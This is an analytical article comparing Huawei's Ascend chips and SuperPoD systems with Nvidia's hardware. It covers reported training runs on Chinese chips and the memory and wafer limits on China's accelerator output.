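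How much this matters depends on the bisection bandwidth, which Huawei doesn't publish. Suppose each chip's share of the links between pods were 0.25 TB/s. If a chip sent data equally to every other chip, seven-eighths of it would leave the pod, and the chip could send only 0.29 TB/s in total before those links filled up. If the software kept 90% of the traffic inside the pod, the chip could use its full 1 TB/s.

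Google and Nvidia also use layered networks. Google joins up to 9,216 Ironwood chips in a system built from 64-chip cubes, and its speed also depends on where the communicating chips are. Nvidia's bandwidth drops ninefold beyond the 72 chips in a rack. Huawei's drops after 64 chips and again after 1,024, but outsiders don't know by how much.

Huawei's connection protocol, UnifiedBus, gives accelerators, ordinary processors and storage one way to address each other, which avoids translating between different kinds of network. It doesn't remove these layers. According to Epoch AI, data still travels over different links and switches at different distances, and Huawei's current systems keep separate networks for some traffic.

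### Workloads that suit a large domain

Inference with a mixture-of-experts model is the best case for a very large domain. Kimi K3, for example, has 896 experts and uses 16 for each token. At 32 users per chip, a 64-chip system holds 14 experts on each chip, and each expert receives an average of 37 tokens per step. An 896-chip system holds one expert on each chip, and each expert receives an average of 512 tokens per step. Each chip in the larger system does the same amount of expert arithmetic but reads only one-fourteenth as many expert weights from memory. At 512 tokens per expert, arithmetic rather than memory would also limit the speed of a 950DT.

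Spreading a model's experts across many chips requires a lot of communication, because nearly every token has to travel to experts on other chips and back at each expert layer. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's lower bandwidth may matter less here, since Huawei reports that 96% of the messages are only two bytes long. For messages that small, the delay in sending each one matters more than bandwidth. But the numbers that represent a single token take up thousands of bytes, so the two-byte messages are probably coordination signals, and the other 4% could easily carry most of the data.

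DeepSeek's recent speed-up on the 950DT is some evidence that this approach works, since it came partly from spreading experts across more chips. However, the 64 chips it used fit in one cabinet, so the result doesn't test the upper layers of the network.

Gradient exchange also suits a layered network. Each cabinet can add up its own chips' gradients and pass on only the total, so the upper layers carry much less data. Tensor parallelism suits it only if the software splits each matrix across chips that are close together.

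In its September announcement, Huawei said communication takes up more than 40% of training time in clusters of ordinary servers. It also cited a simulation of 100,000 chips in which SuperPoDs of about 4,000 chips reached 2.75 times the MFU of eight-chip servers. These figures are hard to reconcile. If communication takes up 40% of the time, removing all of it makes training only 1.67 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.6). A 2.75-fold gain requires the servers to lose at least 64% of their time. In its November release, Huawei gave a more believable figure of 1.6 for the Atlas 950 but didn't name the baseline. Neither gain is measured against Nvidia's racks.

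Xu's forecast for the Atlas 950 was more cautious. A full system would train 17 times as fast as an Atlas 900 A3, but it has 21 times as many chips, so each 950DT would do about 20% less training than a 910C in the same time. Huawei may have assumed 16-bit training, where the 950DT is slower than the 910C, or it may have expected to lose some performance at that scale.

### Is the Atlas 950 6.7 times as powerful as Nvidia's NVL144?

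Xu also said the Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's NVL144, the first Rubin rack. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025) gives the Nvidia totals needed to check this claim.

| | Atlas 950 | NVL144 | Atlas ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 throughput | 8 EFLOPS | 1.2 EFLOPS | 6.7 |
| Chips | 8,192 | 72 | 114 |
| FP8 throughput per chip | 0.98 PFLOPS | 16.7 PFLOPS | 0.06 |
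| FP4 throughput | 16 EFLOPS | 3.6 EFLOPS | 4.4 |

The claim is correct for FP8, but only because the Atlas 950 has 114 times as many chips. Each Rubin is about 17 times as fast as each 950DT, and seven Rubin racks, with 504 chips in total, would outperform the whole system. Xu gave the chip ratio as 56.8 because the name "NVL144" was based on counting each of Rubin's two main dies as a GPU. Nvidia has since renamed the rack NVL72. The 950DT also has two compute dies, so comparing whole packages is fairer.

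Xu's claim of 62 times the interconnect bandwidth also reflects Huawei's much larger number of chips. Each Rubin can send 1.8 times as much data as each 950DT.

The 1,024-chip Atlas 950 that Huawei has shown would have about 1 EFLOPS of FP8 compute, roughly three times as much as a rack of B300s but less than a Rubin rack.

### Power and failures

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 delivers 300 PFLOPS in 16-bit formats and draws 559 kW, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 delivers 180 PFLOPS and draws 145 kW. Huawei's system therefore needs 2.3 times as much power for the same peak throughput. It needs 1.8 times as much for the same memory bandwidth and 1.1 times as much for the same memory capacity.

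The extra electricity costs fairly little. Nvidia's systems would need about 242 kW to match CloudMatrix 384's throughput, so Huawei's customer pays for an extra 317 kW. At $56 per MWh, the 2025 price in some Chinese regions according to Tom's Hardware, this costs about $155,000 a year, or $400 per chip. A shortage of grid connections would be a more serious obstacle than the electricity bill.

The efficiency gap for the current generation is less certain. Cunningham estimates that about three 950DTs match one GB300 in inference, at the same energy per token, which implies that each 950DT draws only about a third as much power. On that basis, Nvidia gets about 1.5 times as much peak FP8 throughput per watt. It also gets about three times as much training per watt, using Cunningham's estimate of eight to ten 950DTs per GB300 for training. But a third looks low, because each chip's share of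 system power in CloudMatrix 384 is 72% of the share in a GB200 rack. If that ratio still held, Nvidia's advantage per watt would be more than three times in peak FP8 and six to seven times in training.

Rubin should widen the gap again, since Nvidia claims it delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt. That figure probably reflects a favourable workload or a comparison with an earlier Blackwell chip, because Rubin's peak throughput is at most 3.9 times the B300's. Even half the claimed improvement would leave the 950DT well behind.

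Using more chips also means more failures. If each chip failed once in five years, a job on 8,192 chips would hit a failure about every five hours. A job on the 504 Rubins, which have slightly more total throughput, would hit one about every three and a half days. Huawei says its Atlas 950 cloud service can recover from a fault within 10 minutes and keep training stable for 40 days, according to City News Service's *Huawei's Latest AI Cluster Service Open For Global Consumers*. If recovery is that quick, a job that fails every five hours would lose only about 3% of its time.

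### Can better systems replace better chips?

Xu told the 2025 conference that Huawei has concentrated on connecting more chips because it has no access to advanced process nodes.

Liao's *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* makes the fullest argument for this strategy. The title refers to a remark by Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that China could compensate for weaker chips by connecting four or ten times as many. The newsletter ChinaTalk had replied that weak chips on slow, fragmented networks could not train the next generation of models. Liao agrees about such networks but thinks ChinaTalk misdescribed Huawei's, and cites CloudMatrix 384 as a counterexample. Liao also thinks critics are wrong to compare individual chips, because Huawei is competing with whole systems.

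In *Huawei's Interconnect Bet*, Liao describes the goal as a system that China can obtain, deploy and improve, even if it isn't the best in the world. Export controls mean that a Chinese company often has to choose between a less efficient domestic system and none at all. Once companies have to use Huawei's systems, their engineers find the faults and improve the software, which makes the next system more useful. Liao thinks even a system half as efficient as Nvidia's could develop this way, but concedes that the stability and real utilisation of large SuperPoDs are unproven.

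The point about availability is strong, and CloudMatrix 384 shows that Huawei can build a large non-blocking system. That system is weaker evidence for the Atlas 950, which has a different kind of network and, at full size, 21 times as many chips.

Epoch AI agrees that large systems are arguably where Huawei is most competitive, but notes that Nvidia can enlarge its systems too. The NVL576 would link 576 Rubin Ultras across several racks. Based on Epoch AI's median estimate for that chip, the system would have about 22 EFLOPS in FP4, more than a full Atlas 950, with one-fourteenth as many chips. The planned Atlas 960 would still be ahead, at 60 EFLOPS. Nvidia's following generation, Feynman, could link 1,152 chips. Nvidia could also build a layered network of thousands of chips, but this would require many more switches and optical modules, and Nvidia has less reason to accept that expense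 while 72 of its chips can handle so much of the work.

A better network raises the share of peak throughput that a cluster uses (its MFU), but it can't raise the peak. If better links lifted a Huawei cluster's MFU from 30% to 45%, training would be 1.5 times as fast, but Nvidia's lead in throughput per chip is far larger than that. Huawei would have to make up the rest with more chips, so its strategy depends on how many it can manufacture.

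## What has been trained on Chinese chips

The number of chips Huawei's strategy needs depends on how much of their peak throughput a real training run can use. Several Chinese companies say they have pre-trained large models on domestic chips, the largest with about 10^25 operations. But according to Cunningham, DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the country's best-known laboratories, still appear to keep Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

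The table lists the main reported cases. The last column matters because few of the developers have published a full account.

| Model | Chinese chips | Stage | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE (Huawei) | about 6,000 Ascends | pre-training and post-training | Huawei's paper |
| DeepSeek R2 | Ascends, number unknown | training attempt, reportedly failed | press report |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu) | Ascends, number unknown | reportedly all training | press reports |
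| DeepSeek V4 | Ascends, number unknown | some training, stage unclear | press report |
| A DeepSeek model | about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | post-training | press report |
| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan) | more than 50,000, type unnamed | pre-training and post-training | Meituan's model card and blog |
| Seed-OSS (ByteDance) | type and number unknown | pre-training | press report |
| Xing4.1-Preview (China Telecom) | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | pre-training onwards | press reports |

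### Operations, utilisation and lost time

The usual estimate of the arithmetic in a pre-training run is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where *N* is the number of parameters (weights) and *D* is the number of training tokens. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations as the software works out how to adjust the weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, *N* counts only the active parameters, meaning those that a token actually passes through. The formula omits some work, notably attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones.

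Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of peak throughput that goes into the model's own calculations, excludes any calculation that a chip repeats to save memory. Developers usually measure MFU while training is running normally, so they need a separate figure for productive time, the share of elapsed time in which the run advances. With *n* chips of peak throughput *P*, a run takes

$$t = \frac{C}{n \times P \times \text{MFU} \times \text{productive time}}$$

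Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 provides a good benchmark for Nvidia hardware. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s at 38% to 43% model FLOPs utilization (MFU). The cluster spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, despite 466 interruptions in 54 days.

### Pangu Ultra MoE

The most detailed account of a large run on Ascend chips comes from Huawei's own Pangu Team (2025), in *Pangu Ultra MoE*. The model has 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active. The team started at 18.9% MFU on about 4,000 chips and reached 30.0% on about 6,000. The paper gives the gains relative to the starting point, and applying them to 18.9% gives these levels:

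| Change, added in order | MFU | Gain from this step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 18.9% | |
| More selective recomputation and swapping | 21.9% | 16% |
| Overlapping communication with arithmetic | 24.3% | 11% |
| Fewer delays from the host processor | 28.2% | 16% |
| Merged operations | 30.0% | 6% |

Recomputation saves memory by discarding intermediate results after the forward pass and calculating them again when the chip needs them. Standard software recomputes entire layers. Huawei recomputed only results that take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic to recalculate, and moved some others to the host computer's memory until the chip needed them.

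The overlap let 95% of the communication between chips run during calculations. The host processor, which sends instructions to the accelerators, was a less obvious problem. When it fell behind, the accelerators sat idle, so the team removed many of the points at which the two had to wait for each other. The team also merged small operations to reduce memory accesses.

Huawei also designed the model to suit the chip. The team simulated around 10,000 possible designs and chose one whose matrices divide evenly into the 16-by-16 blocks that an Ascend's matrix unit handles. The simulator predicted 15.5 seconds for a training step that took 17.2. A company that brings an existing design to Ascend chips would not get all the benefit of tailoring the model to them.

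The 30% figure needs care, because the paper's own throughput implies a lower one under the simple formula. The cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second:

$$\frac{6 \times 39 \times 10^9 \times 1.46 \times 10^6}{6{,}000} \approx 57\ \text{TFLOPS per chip}$$

The paper describes the hardware as the 910B platform, but 57 TFLOPS is only 15% of the 910B's peak of about 376. The same twofold difference appears at the starting point. Huawei presumably counted attention and other work that the formula leaves out, and may have used one of the slower versions of the 910B. Either way, dividing 6*ND* by 30% of the usual 910B peak underestimates the training time by about half.

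DeepSeek's V3, trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800s in 2024, is a closer comparison than Llama because it is a mixture-of-experts model of similar size to Pangu. DeepSeek reported that training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.66 million chip-hours, with 37 billion parameters active per token. By the same formula, that is about 343 TFLOPS per chip, six times what Huawei got from each Ascend. At Pangu's training speed, 6,000 Ascends would need 117 days to process the same number of tokens, while DeepSeek needed about 54 days with a third as many chips.

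Most of that sixfold gap comes from the chips' peak throughput. DeepSeek trained largely in FP8, and the H800's FP8 peak is 5.3 times the 910B's 16-bit peak. DeepSeek used 17% of the H800's FP8 peak, not much better than Huawei's 15% on the 910B. The comparison slightly favors Huawei, because DeepSeek's chip-hours should include some interruptions, while Huawei's figure is for steady running. It still suggests that careful engineering can get reasonable use out of Ascend chips, at least at this scale.

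### LongCat-2.0

The largest publicly reported training run on Chinese chips produced LongCat-2.0, which the delivery company Meituan released on 30 June 2026. Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, lists 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active, and more than 35 trillion training tokens. It reports "millions of accelerator-days" of pre-training, with no rollbacks to an earlier checkpoint and no unrecoverable loss spikes.

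*LongCat 2.0* (Nugraha, 2026) reports that Meituan has published a launch post but no technical paper. In the post, Meituan gives the number of chips as more than 50,000 but calls them only "alternative hardware platforms", without naming them or saying they are Chinese. However, Meituan told the press that the chips were domestic, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*.

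The compute estimate is straightforward:

$$6 \times 48 \times 10^9 \times 35 \times 10^{12} \approx 1.0 \times 10^{25}\ \text{operations}$$

That is about three times DeepSeek V3's figure. The resulting model is competitive but not a leader. In Meituan's own comparison, it scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, against 69.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

### Which chips Meituan used

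Meituan says in its post that its accelerators have much less memory per device than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 GB. Cunningham concludes that this rules out the Ascend 910C, which has 128 GB, and both versions of the 950, and that Meituan used the 64 GB 910B or a similar chip. BestHub's *Beyond DeepSeek V4* reports that Meituan reduced peak memory use from a typical 80 GB to 60 GB, which would just fit on a 910B.

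However, the evidence doesn't rule out the 910C. That chip has two dies with 64 GB each, and Huawei's software can treat each die as a separate device. xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, lists the 64 GB per die among the clues behind a widely repeated guess that Meituan used 910Cs. The network is another clue, because Meituan grouped its chips into superpods of up to 48 machines, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has 48 machines with eight 910Cs each.

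Meituan may therefore have used about 25,000 910Cs and counted each die as an accelerator. This would not change the estimated training time, because one 910C die has about the same throughput as a 910B. Fifty thousand complete 910Cs would have twice the throughput, but that reading conflicts with Meituan's memory figure.

Meituan probably trained LongCat-2.0 on some kind of Huawei chip, though it has not confirmed the supplier. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's post, notes that the company acknowledged HCCL, Huawei's library for communication between chips.

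### How long the LongCat run took

According to Tabbit's summary, which gives no exact figure, pre-training took more than a month. Cunningham's base case is 33 days, or about 1.7 million accelerator-days, assuming 30% MFU and productive time between 40% and 75%. But the 30% comes from Pangu Ultra MoE, where the simple formula gives only 15%. The table shows how many days 50,000 devices with the 910B's throughput would need at each level.

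| MFU, measured with 6*ND* | 40% productive time | 75% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 103 days | 55 days | 42 days |
| 30% | 52 days | 28 days | 21 days |

The 98% column is based on Meituan's training of its previous model. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025) reports 98.48% availability over 30 days of training on tens of thousands of accelerators, which it also does not name. Availability is close to productive time, though it may not subtract every hour lost after a failure.

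If "millions of accelerator-days" means at least two million, 50,000 chips would have needed at least 40 days, and the cluster would have used no more than about 15.5% of its peak compute for useful training. Cunningham's assumptions allow this if the cluster made progress only half the time. A simpler explanation is that it ran almost continuously at 15% MFU, the level that Pangu's throughput implies. Without Meituan's actual MFU or failure log, nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right. The difference matters for a larger run because low productive time usually gets worse as a cluster grows.

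The published improvements are inconclusive. Nugraha quotes Meituan's claim of over 35% more training throughput than a naive implementation. xyzlabs relays claims that MFU rose 1.5-fold to above 30% and that daily failures fell by more than 70%. On the same model and chips, MFU and throughput should rise by the same factor, so the 35% and 1.5-fold gains must have different baselines. Cunningham attributes the 1.5-fold gain and the fall in failures to Huawei, and notes that Huawei gave no baseline for either.

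### China Telecom, Zhipu and ByteDance

China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, released the weights of Xing4.1-Preview in late November 2026. The model has 285 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active, and the company trained it on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs with Huawei's MindSpore software, according to *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal calls it the largest open-weight model trained entirely on Chinese technology, but LongCat-2.0 has more than five times as many parameters.

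The company also streamed its training system live for three days, showing the status of more than 8,000 Ascend cards, according to *China's full-stack AI ecosystem matures* in the state-run newspaper Global Times. That is unusually open, but a status display doesn't show MFU. The size of the run is also unclear without a token count. If China Telecom used 20 trillion tokens, the run would have taken about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of LongCat-2.0's total. At 15% overall efficiency, the cluster could have finished it in about 26 days.

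The evidence that GLM-5 was trained on Chinese chips is weaker. Several outlets reported in February 2026 that the Chinese laboratory Zhipu had trained the model only on Huawei chips. Zhipu's technical report gives 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens, or about 7 × 10^24 operations, which would make it one of the largest runs on domestic chips. But the report's section on Chinese hardware describes running the finished model on chips from seven suppliers, including Huawei, which is much easier than pre-training on them. Zhipu did have a strong reason to use Chinese chips, because the US put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025.

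Global Times also reports that ByteDance's research division confirmed it had pre-trained its open Seed-OSS models on domestic chips. The newspaper does not name the chip or give the number used. ByteDance is one of China's largest AI developers, so this may be an important sign of wider adoption, but the company described the work as a way to gain experience for larger training later.

### DeepSeek's attempts

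DeepSeek is the most interesting case because it is very good at using Nvidia's chips and has also tried Ascend chips for demanding work. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to train R2, its planned reasoning model, on Ascends. Persistent technical problems kept DeepSeek from completing a successful training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, so it went back to Nvidia for training and used Ascends for inference. The newspaper's sources blamed unstable hardware, slow links between chips and weaker software. DeepSeek has not published its own account, so it isn't clear how large the attempt was or which problem stopped it.

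That failure came only a few months after Huawei reported 30% MFU for Pangu Ultra MoE. The two results are compatible because Huawei's engineers know the chip's faults and could choose a model that suited it, whereas DeepSeek had to move its own methods to unfamiliar hardware. Those methods rely on FP8, which the Ascends available at the time did not support.

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. Huawei announced that the Ascend 950 would support it, and Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of the training. Cunningham points out that Huawei did not specify which stage. The chips could therefore have been used for anything from a small fine-tuning job to part of pre-training.

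Post-training is the more plausible use, since much of it is inference on independent copies of the model, so a failed chip interrupts one copy rather than the whole cluster. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascends running mostly the smaller V4 Flash could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day. DeepSeek's estimated demand from its API and business customers is 3 to 10 trillion. If these estimates are right, DeepSeek could serve its paying users and still have chips left for much of its post-training.

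Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, describes the post-training of a DeepSeek model on about 1,000 910Cs, which is direct evidence that Ascends can handle this stage. Post-training a model this large is a real test of the hardware because the chips have to synchronise their weight updates. But it is far shorter than pre-training and starts with a model that already works. Feng also reports that Chinese chipmakers have succeeded in inference but are struggling with training.

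### CANN and CUDA

Many of the difficulties come from software. Nvidia introduced CUDA, its platform for programming its chips, in 2006. CUDA includes a compiler, debugging tools and libraries of kernels, which are small programs that each carry out a single operation, such as matrix multiplication. Most researchers write their models in PyTorch, a general framework that calls CUDA's kernels when it runs on Nvidia hardware, so they rarely have to think about the chip.

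CANN is Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, and HCCL handles communication between chips. Developers can use either Huawei's MindSpore framework or an adapted version of PyTorch. A PyTorch model should need few changes to run on an Ascend, but a kernel may be missing or slow, and fewer outside engineers have already found and fixed such problems. Meituan wrote in its launch post that the software community around its accelerators is less developed than Nvidia's.

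Adding numbers in a different order can change the rounding, so two runs of the same calculation may not match exactly. A deterministic kernel always gives the same result, so engineers can repeat a calculation to check whether a chip has silently corrupted it. BestHub reports that deterministic kernels on domestic chips were originally 20 to 70 times slower than ordinary ones. Meituan rewrote a key attention kernel and cut the slowdown to about 5%. It had to solve this problem before it could train reliably on 50,000 chips, because a 20-fold slowdown in a common operation would have made the run impractical.

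Developers can also adapt the model to the chip. China Telecom and Huawei changed Xing4.1-Preview's design because Ascends are relatively weak at vector operations. The redesign and changes to the training software together raised throughput by 15% to 30%, according to Global Times.

AI coding agents may reduce the effort this work takes. In *ForgeTrain* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote dedicated training software for seven combinations of model and chip, using Nvidia H100s and Ascend 910s. The agent first had to reproduce an established framework's results bit for bit, and could then change the code to make it faster. All seven versions achieved higher MFU than the framework they started from, with gains of 4.7% to 33.2%. The models were small, such as an 8-billion-parameter version of MiniCPM4, so the experiment didn't test the network and reliability problems of a huge cluster.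 Agents improved training on both companies' chips, but they should help Huawei more because it has more missing software to write.

### Why leading laboratories still choose Nvidia

Meituan's run is strong evidence that Chinese chips can pre-train a large model. Even if Meituan overstates its claim about loss spikes, it released a working model, and its compute, memory and duration figures are consistent with each other. Pangu Ultra MoE and Xing4.1-Preview make it less likely that LongCat-2.0 was a fluke. Cunningham considers Meituan's account technically feasible, though outsiders cannot verify it.

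The list of developers is less encouraging for Huawei. Huawei built Pangu to show what its own chips could do, China Telecom is state-owned, and Zhipu had unusually poor access to American technology. Meituan is a better commercial example, but its main business doesn't depend on having the best model. DeepSeek and Moonshot compete much more directly on model quality, and a failed run could set them back months.

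Chinese laboratories have reason to prefer Nvidia chips even if Ascends work. DeepSeek got about six times as much training from each H800 as Huawei got from each Ascend in the Pangu run, and Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's newer GB300 is equivalent to eight to ten of Huawei's 950DTs. A laboratory with enough Nvidia chips for its main run can use its Ascends for inference, experiments and post-training, where their disadvantage is smaller. This division of work is not evidence that pre-training on Chinese chips is impossible.

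It also depends on continued access to Nvidia chips. The November 2026 rule on rented computing could leave some laboratories choosing between a slow domestic training run and a smaller model. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, has already said limited computing power was the biggest constraint on its new M4 model, according to Global Times.

None of these pre-training runs is known to have used the 950DT, Huawei's first FP8 training chip. All the Ascend chips identified belong to the 910 series, which has no FP8 units, so these runs do not show whether the 950DT can deliver its extra throughput over a long run. A successful pre-training run by DeepSeek on 950DTs would be much stronger evidence than another demonstration by Huawei, especially if DeepSeek published the chip-hours.

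## How many accelerators China can make

A company's output of computing power is the number of chips it makes times the throughput of each chip. Huawei is behind Nvidia on both, and the two gaps multiply. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, almost twice the 800,000 it made in 2025, while Nvidia ships 5.9 million accelerators. In H100-equivalents (H100e), that gives:

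$$\text{Huawei: } 1.5\text{M} \times 0.59 = 0.88\text{M} \qquad\qquad \text{Nvidia: } 5.9\text{M} \times 3.9 = 23\text{M}$$

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip is 6.6 times as fast, so it produces about 26 times as much computing power. Huawei's output of computing power is just under 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

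The Nvidia total is uncertain. It averages 3.9 H100e per chip, but a B300 is worth only 2.3 H100e in FP8. Either about a quarter of Nvidia's 2026 chips are Rubins, which are due only in the last three months of the year, or Epoch AI gave the B300 credit for its faster FP4 arithmetic. If Nvidia shipped only B300s, it would produce 13.6 million H100e, and Huawei's output would be 6.5% of that.

Other forecasts also put Huawei's output at a few percent of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* aggressively assumes that Huawei will make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, but still puts its output at only 4% of Nvidia's in the first year and 2% in the second. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) puts China's 2026 output at 1% to 2% of US production. According to the Hudson Institute, the Institute for Progress'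 underlying figure for Huawei is 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, or about 140,000 to 370,000 H100e. That is less than half of Epoch AI's estimate, probably because the two estimates count different sources of memory.

### Where the memory comes from

Epoch AI estimates how much memory Huawei can get from each source and which chips that memory fits. The last two columns below combine its unit estimates with the chips' announced specifications for arithmetic and memory bandwidth, respectively.

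| Chip | Memory | Units | H100e by arithmetic | H100e by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | probably LPDDR from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 | 360,000 |
| 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 | 410,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 | 290,000 |
| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |

Only about a seventh of the computing power comes from chips with Chinese HBM. The 950DTs provide about 160,000 H100e, which is within the Institute for Progress's range, so most of the difference between the two forecasts comes from the 950PR and the foreign stockpile.

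Half of the 1.5 million units are 950PRs, a number that comes from a press report that Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of them. Epoch AI thinks CXMT makes enough LPDDR for these cards, but Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* describes their memory as HBM. If that is right, 750,000 cards with 112 GB each would need almost four times as much HBM as the 240,000 950DTs, and nobody has identified a source for it. Either the cards use cheaper memory, as Epoch AI infers, or Huawei will ship far fewer of them.

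Counting each 910C at its actual speed on FP8 work and every 950PR as the 28-core version would cut the total to about 630,000 H100e.

### Why HBM runs out first

Chinese companies built up their HBM stockpile before the US controls took effect. Samsung alone sent 7 million stacks to China in the month between the announcement and enforcement, according to Patel and colleagues, who put the whole stockpile at 13 million. Epoch AI estimates what Huawei had left at the start of 2026 as follows:

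1. Huawei received 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks of 16 GB.
2. It made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, which contain 6.1 million stacks.
3. About 20% of packages failed in assembly, so these chips used up 7.6 million stacks.
4. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, after the same losses.

HBM smuggled in 2025 left enough of the stockpile unused to make another 150,000 910Cs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026.

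Logic dies were much easier to get than high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that China could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had HBM for every logic die. They expected CXMT to make only about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and concluded that Huawei's production would fall without smuggling.

According to Epoch AI's figures, production nearly doubled instead, because half of the new chips don't need HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for leading models. Production of chips that do use HBM was closer to their forecast, falling slightly from about 805,000 in 2025 to 750,000 in 2026.

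### Smuggled memory

The estimate for smuggled HBM is the weakest part of the total, and Epoch AI calls it highly speculative. It is based on the revenue of two Samsung distributors that allegedly smuggled HBM to China. Any revenue above their normal level is counted as smuggling and converted to memory at $15 per GB. Patel and colleagues believed that this route had closed by September 2025, when the distributors' revenue was back to normal, though they thought there could be other routes.

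The assumed price may also be too low, in which case the same revenue represents less memory. Chinese chipmakers pay several times the usual price for HBM on the grey market, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*.

HBM smuggling would have to grow enormously to change the comparison with Nvidia. Epoch AI considers a case where Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese manufacturers supply. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per GB. Huawei would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

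### How fast CXMT can grow

Once the stockpile is gone, CXMT will have to supply most of Huawei's HBM. Epoch AI bases its figures for CXMT's HBM production on estimates from SemiAnalysis, which also published Patel and colleagues' forecast. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT's wafer use for HBM will grow from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished accelerator, so much of the growth in 2026 won't produce chips until 2027. If Epoch AI had ignored that delay and used 30,000 wafers a month for all of 2026, its estimate for domestic HBM would have been four times as high.

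Even the estimate of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM may be too high. Tom's Hardware reported in late November that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT's yield on HBM3E, the generation used in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, was 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that only a fifth of the output of the older HBM3 is usable. Epoch AI also assumes a small supply from XMC, a foundry in Wuhan, but XMC has been building its HBM line since early 2024 and nobody has confirmed any production. Huawei doesn't name the supplier of the fast memory it is getting for its 950DTs.

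CXMT also has a commercial reason to go slowly. Ordinary DRAM is so scarce that its gross margin was almost 85% in the first half of 2026, and it gives up some of that income on each wafer it moves to HBM. Pressure to supply Chinese accelerator designers may outweigh that loss. CXMT has at least started limited production of HBM3E, as The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported. Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon are testing it and could use it in products in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

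Prices suggest that HBM isn't the only shortage. The Standard reports that during 2026 the price of the 910C rose from about 90,000 yuan to more than 110,000, and that of the 950PR from about 60,000 to more than 80,000. The 950PR's price rose by a larger percentage even though the chip probably contains no HBM. The general DRAM shortage or a shortage of logic wafers could explain that.

### SMIC's wafers

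Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025. They estimated that it would be able to make 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by then, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei would need at most 20,000 of those monthly wafers for its Ascend chips.

Later reports put SMIC's output much lower. *Nikkei* reported in February 2026 that China made fewer than 20,000 leading-edge wafers a month and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*. The bank UBS estimated 30,000 to 50,000 for all processes at 28 nm and below, which also implies a low figure for 7 nm. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said that some tools the company had bought might sit idle in 2026 because it had been unable to buy the equipment that goes with them.

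The disagreement matters because Huawei's needs fall between the two figures. With 0.26 defects per cm² and 20% of packages lost in assembly, a wafer yields about 20 finished 950s or six 910Cs, counting only perfect dies. Epoch AI's chip mix for 2026 would then take about 11,000 wafers a month. That is an upper limit, because Huawei also sells dies with faulty cores and had 910C dies in stock. Huawei's phone chips use the same production lines, and making 40 million a year, for example, would take another 10,000 wafers a month. The total of 21,000 is about a third of the monthly capacity that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026, but slightly more than *Nikkei*'s entire figure.

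By July, wafer supply was again a common worry. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, called SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint than China's ability to design chips. Quite possibly, Huawei is short of memory while smaller designers, with less claim on SMIC's capacity, are short of wafers.

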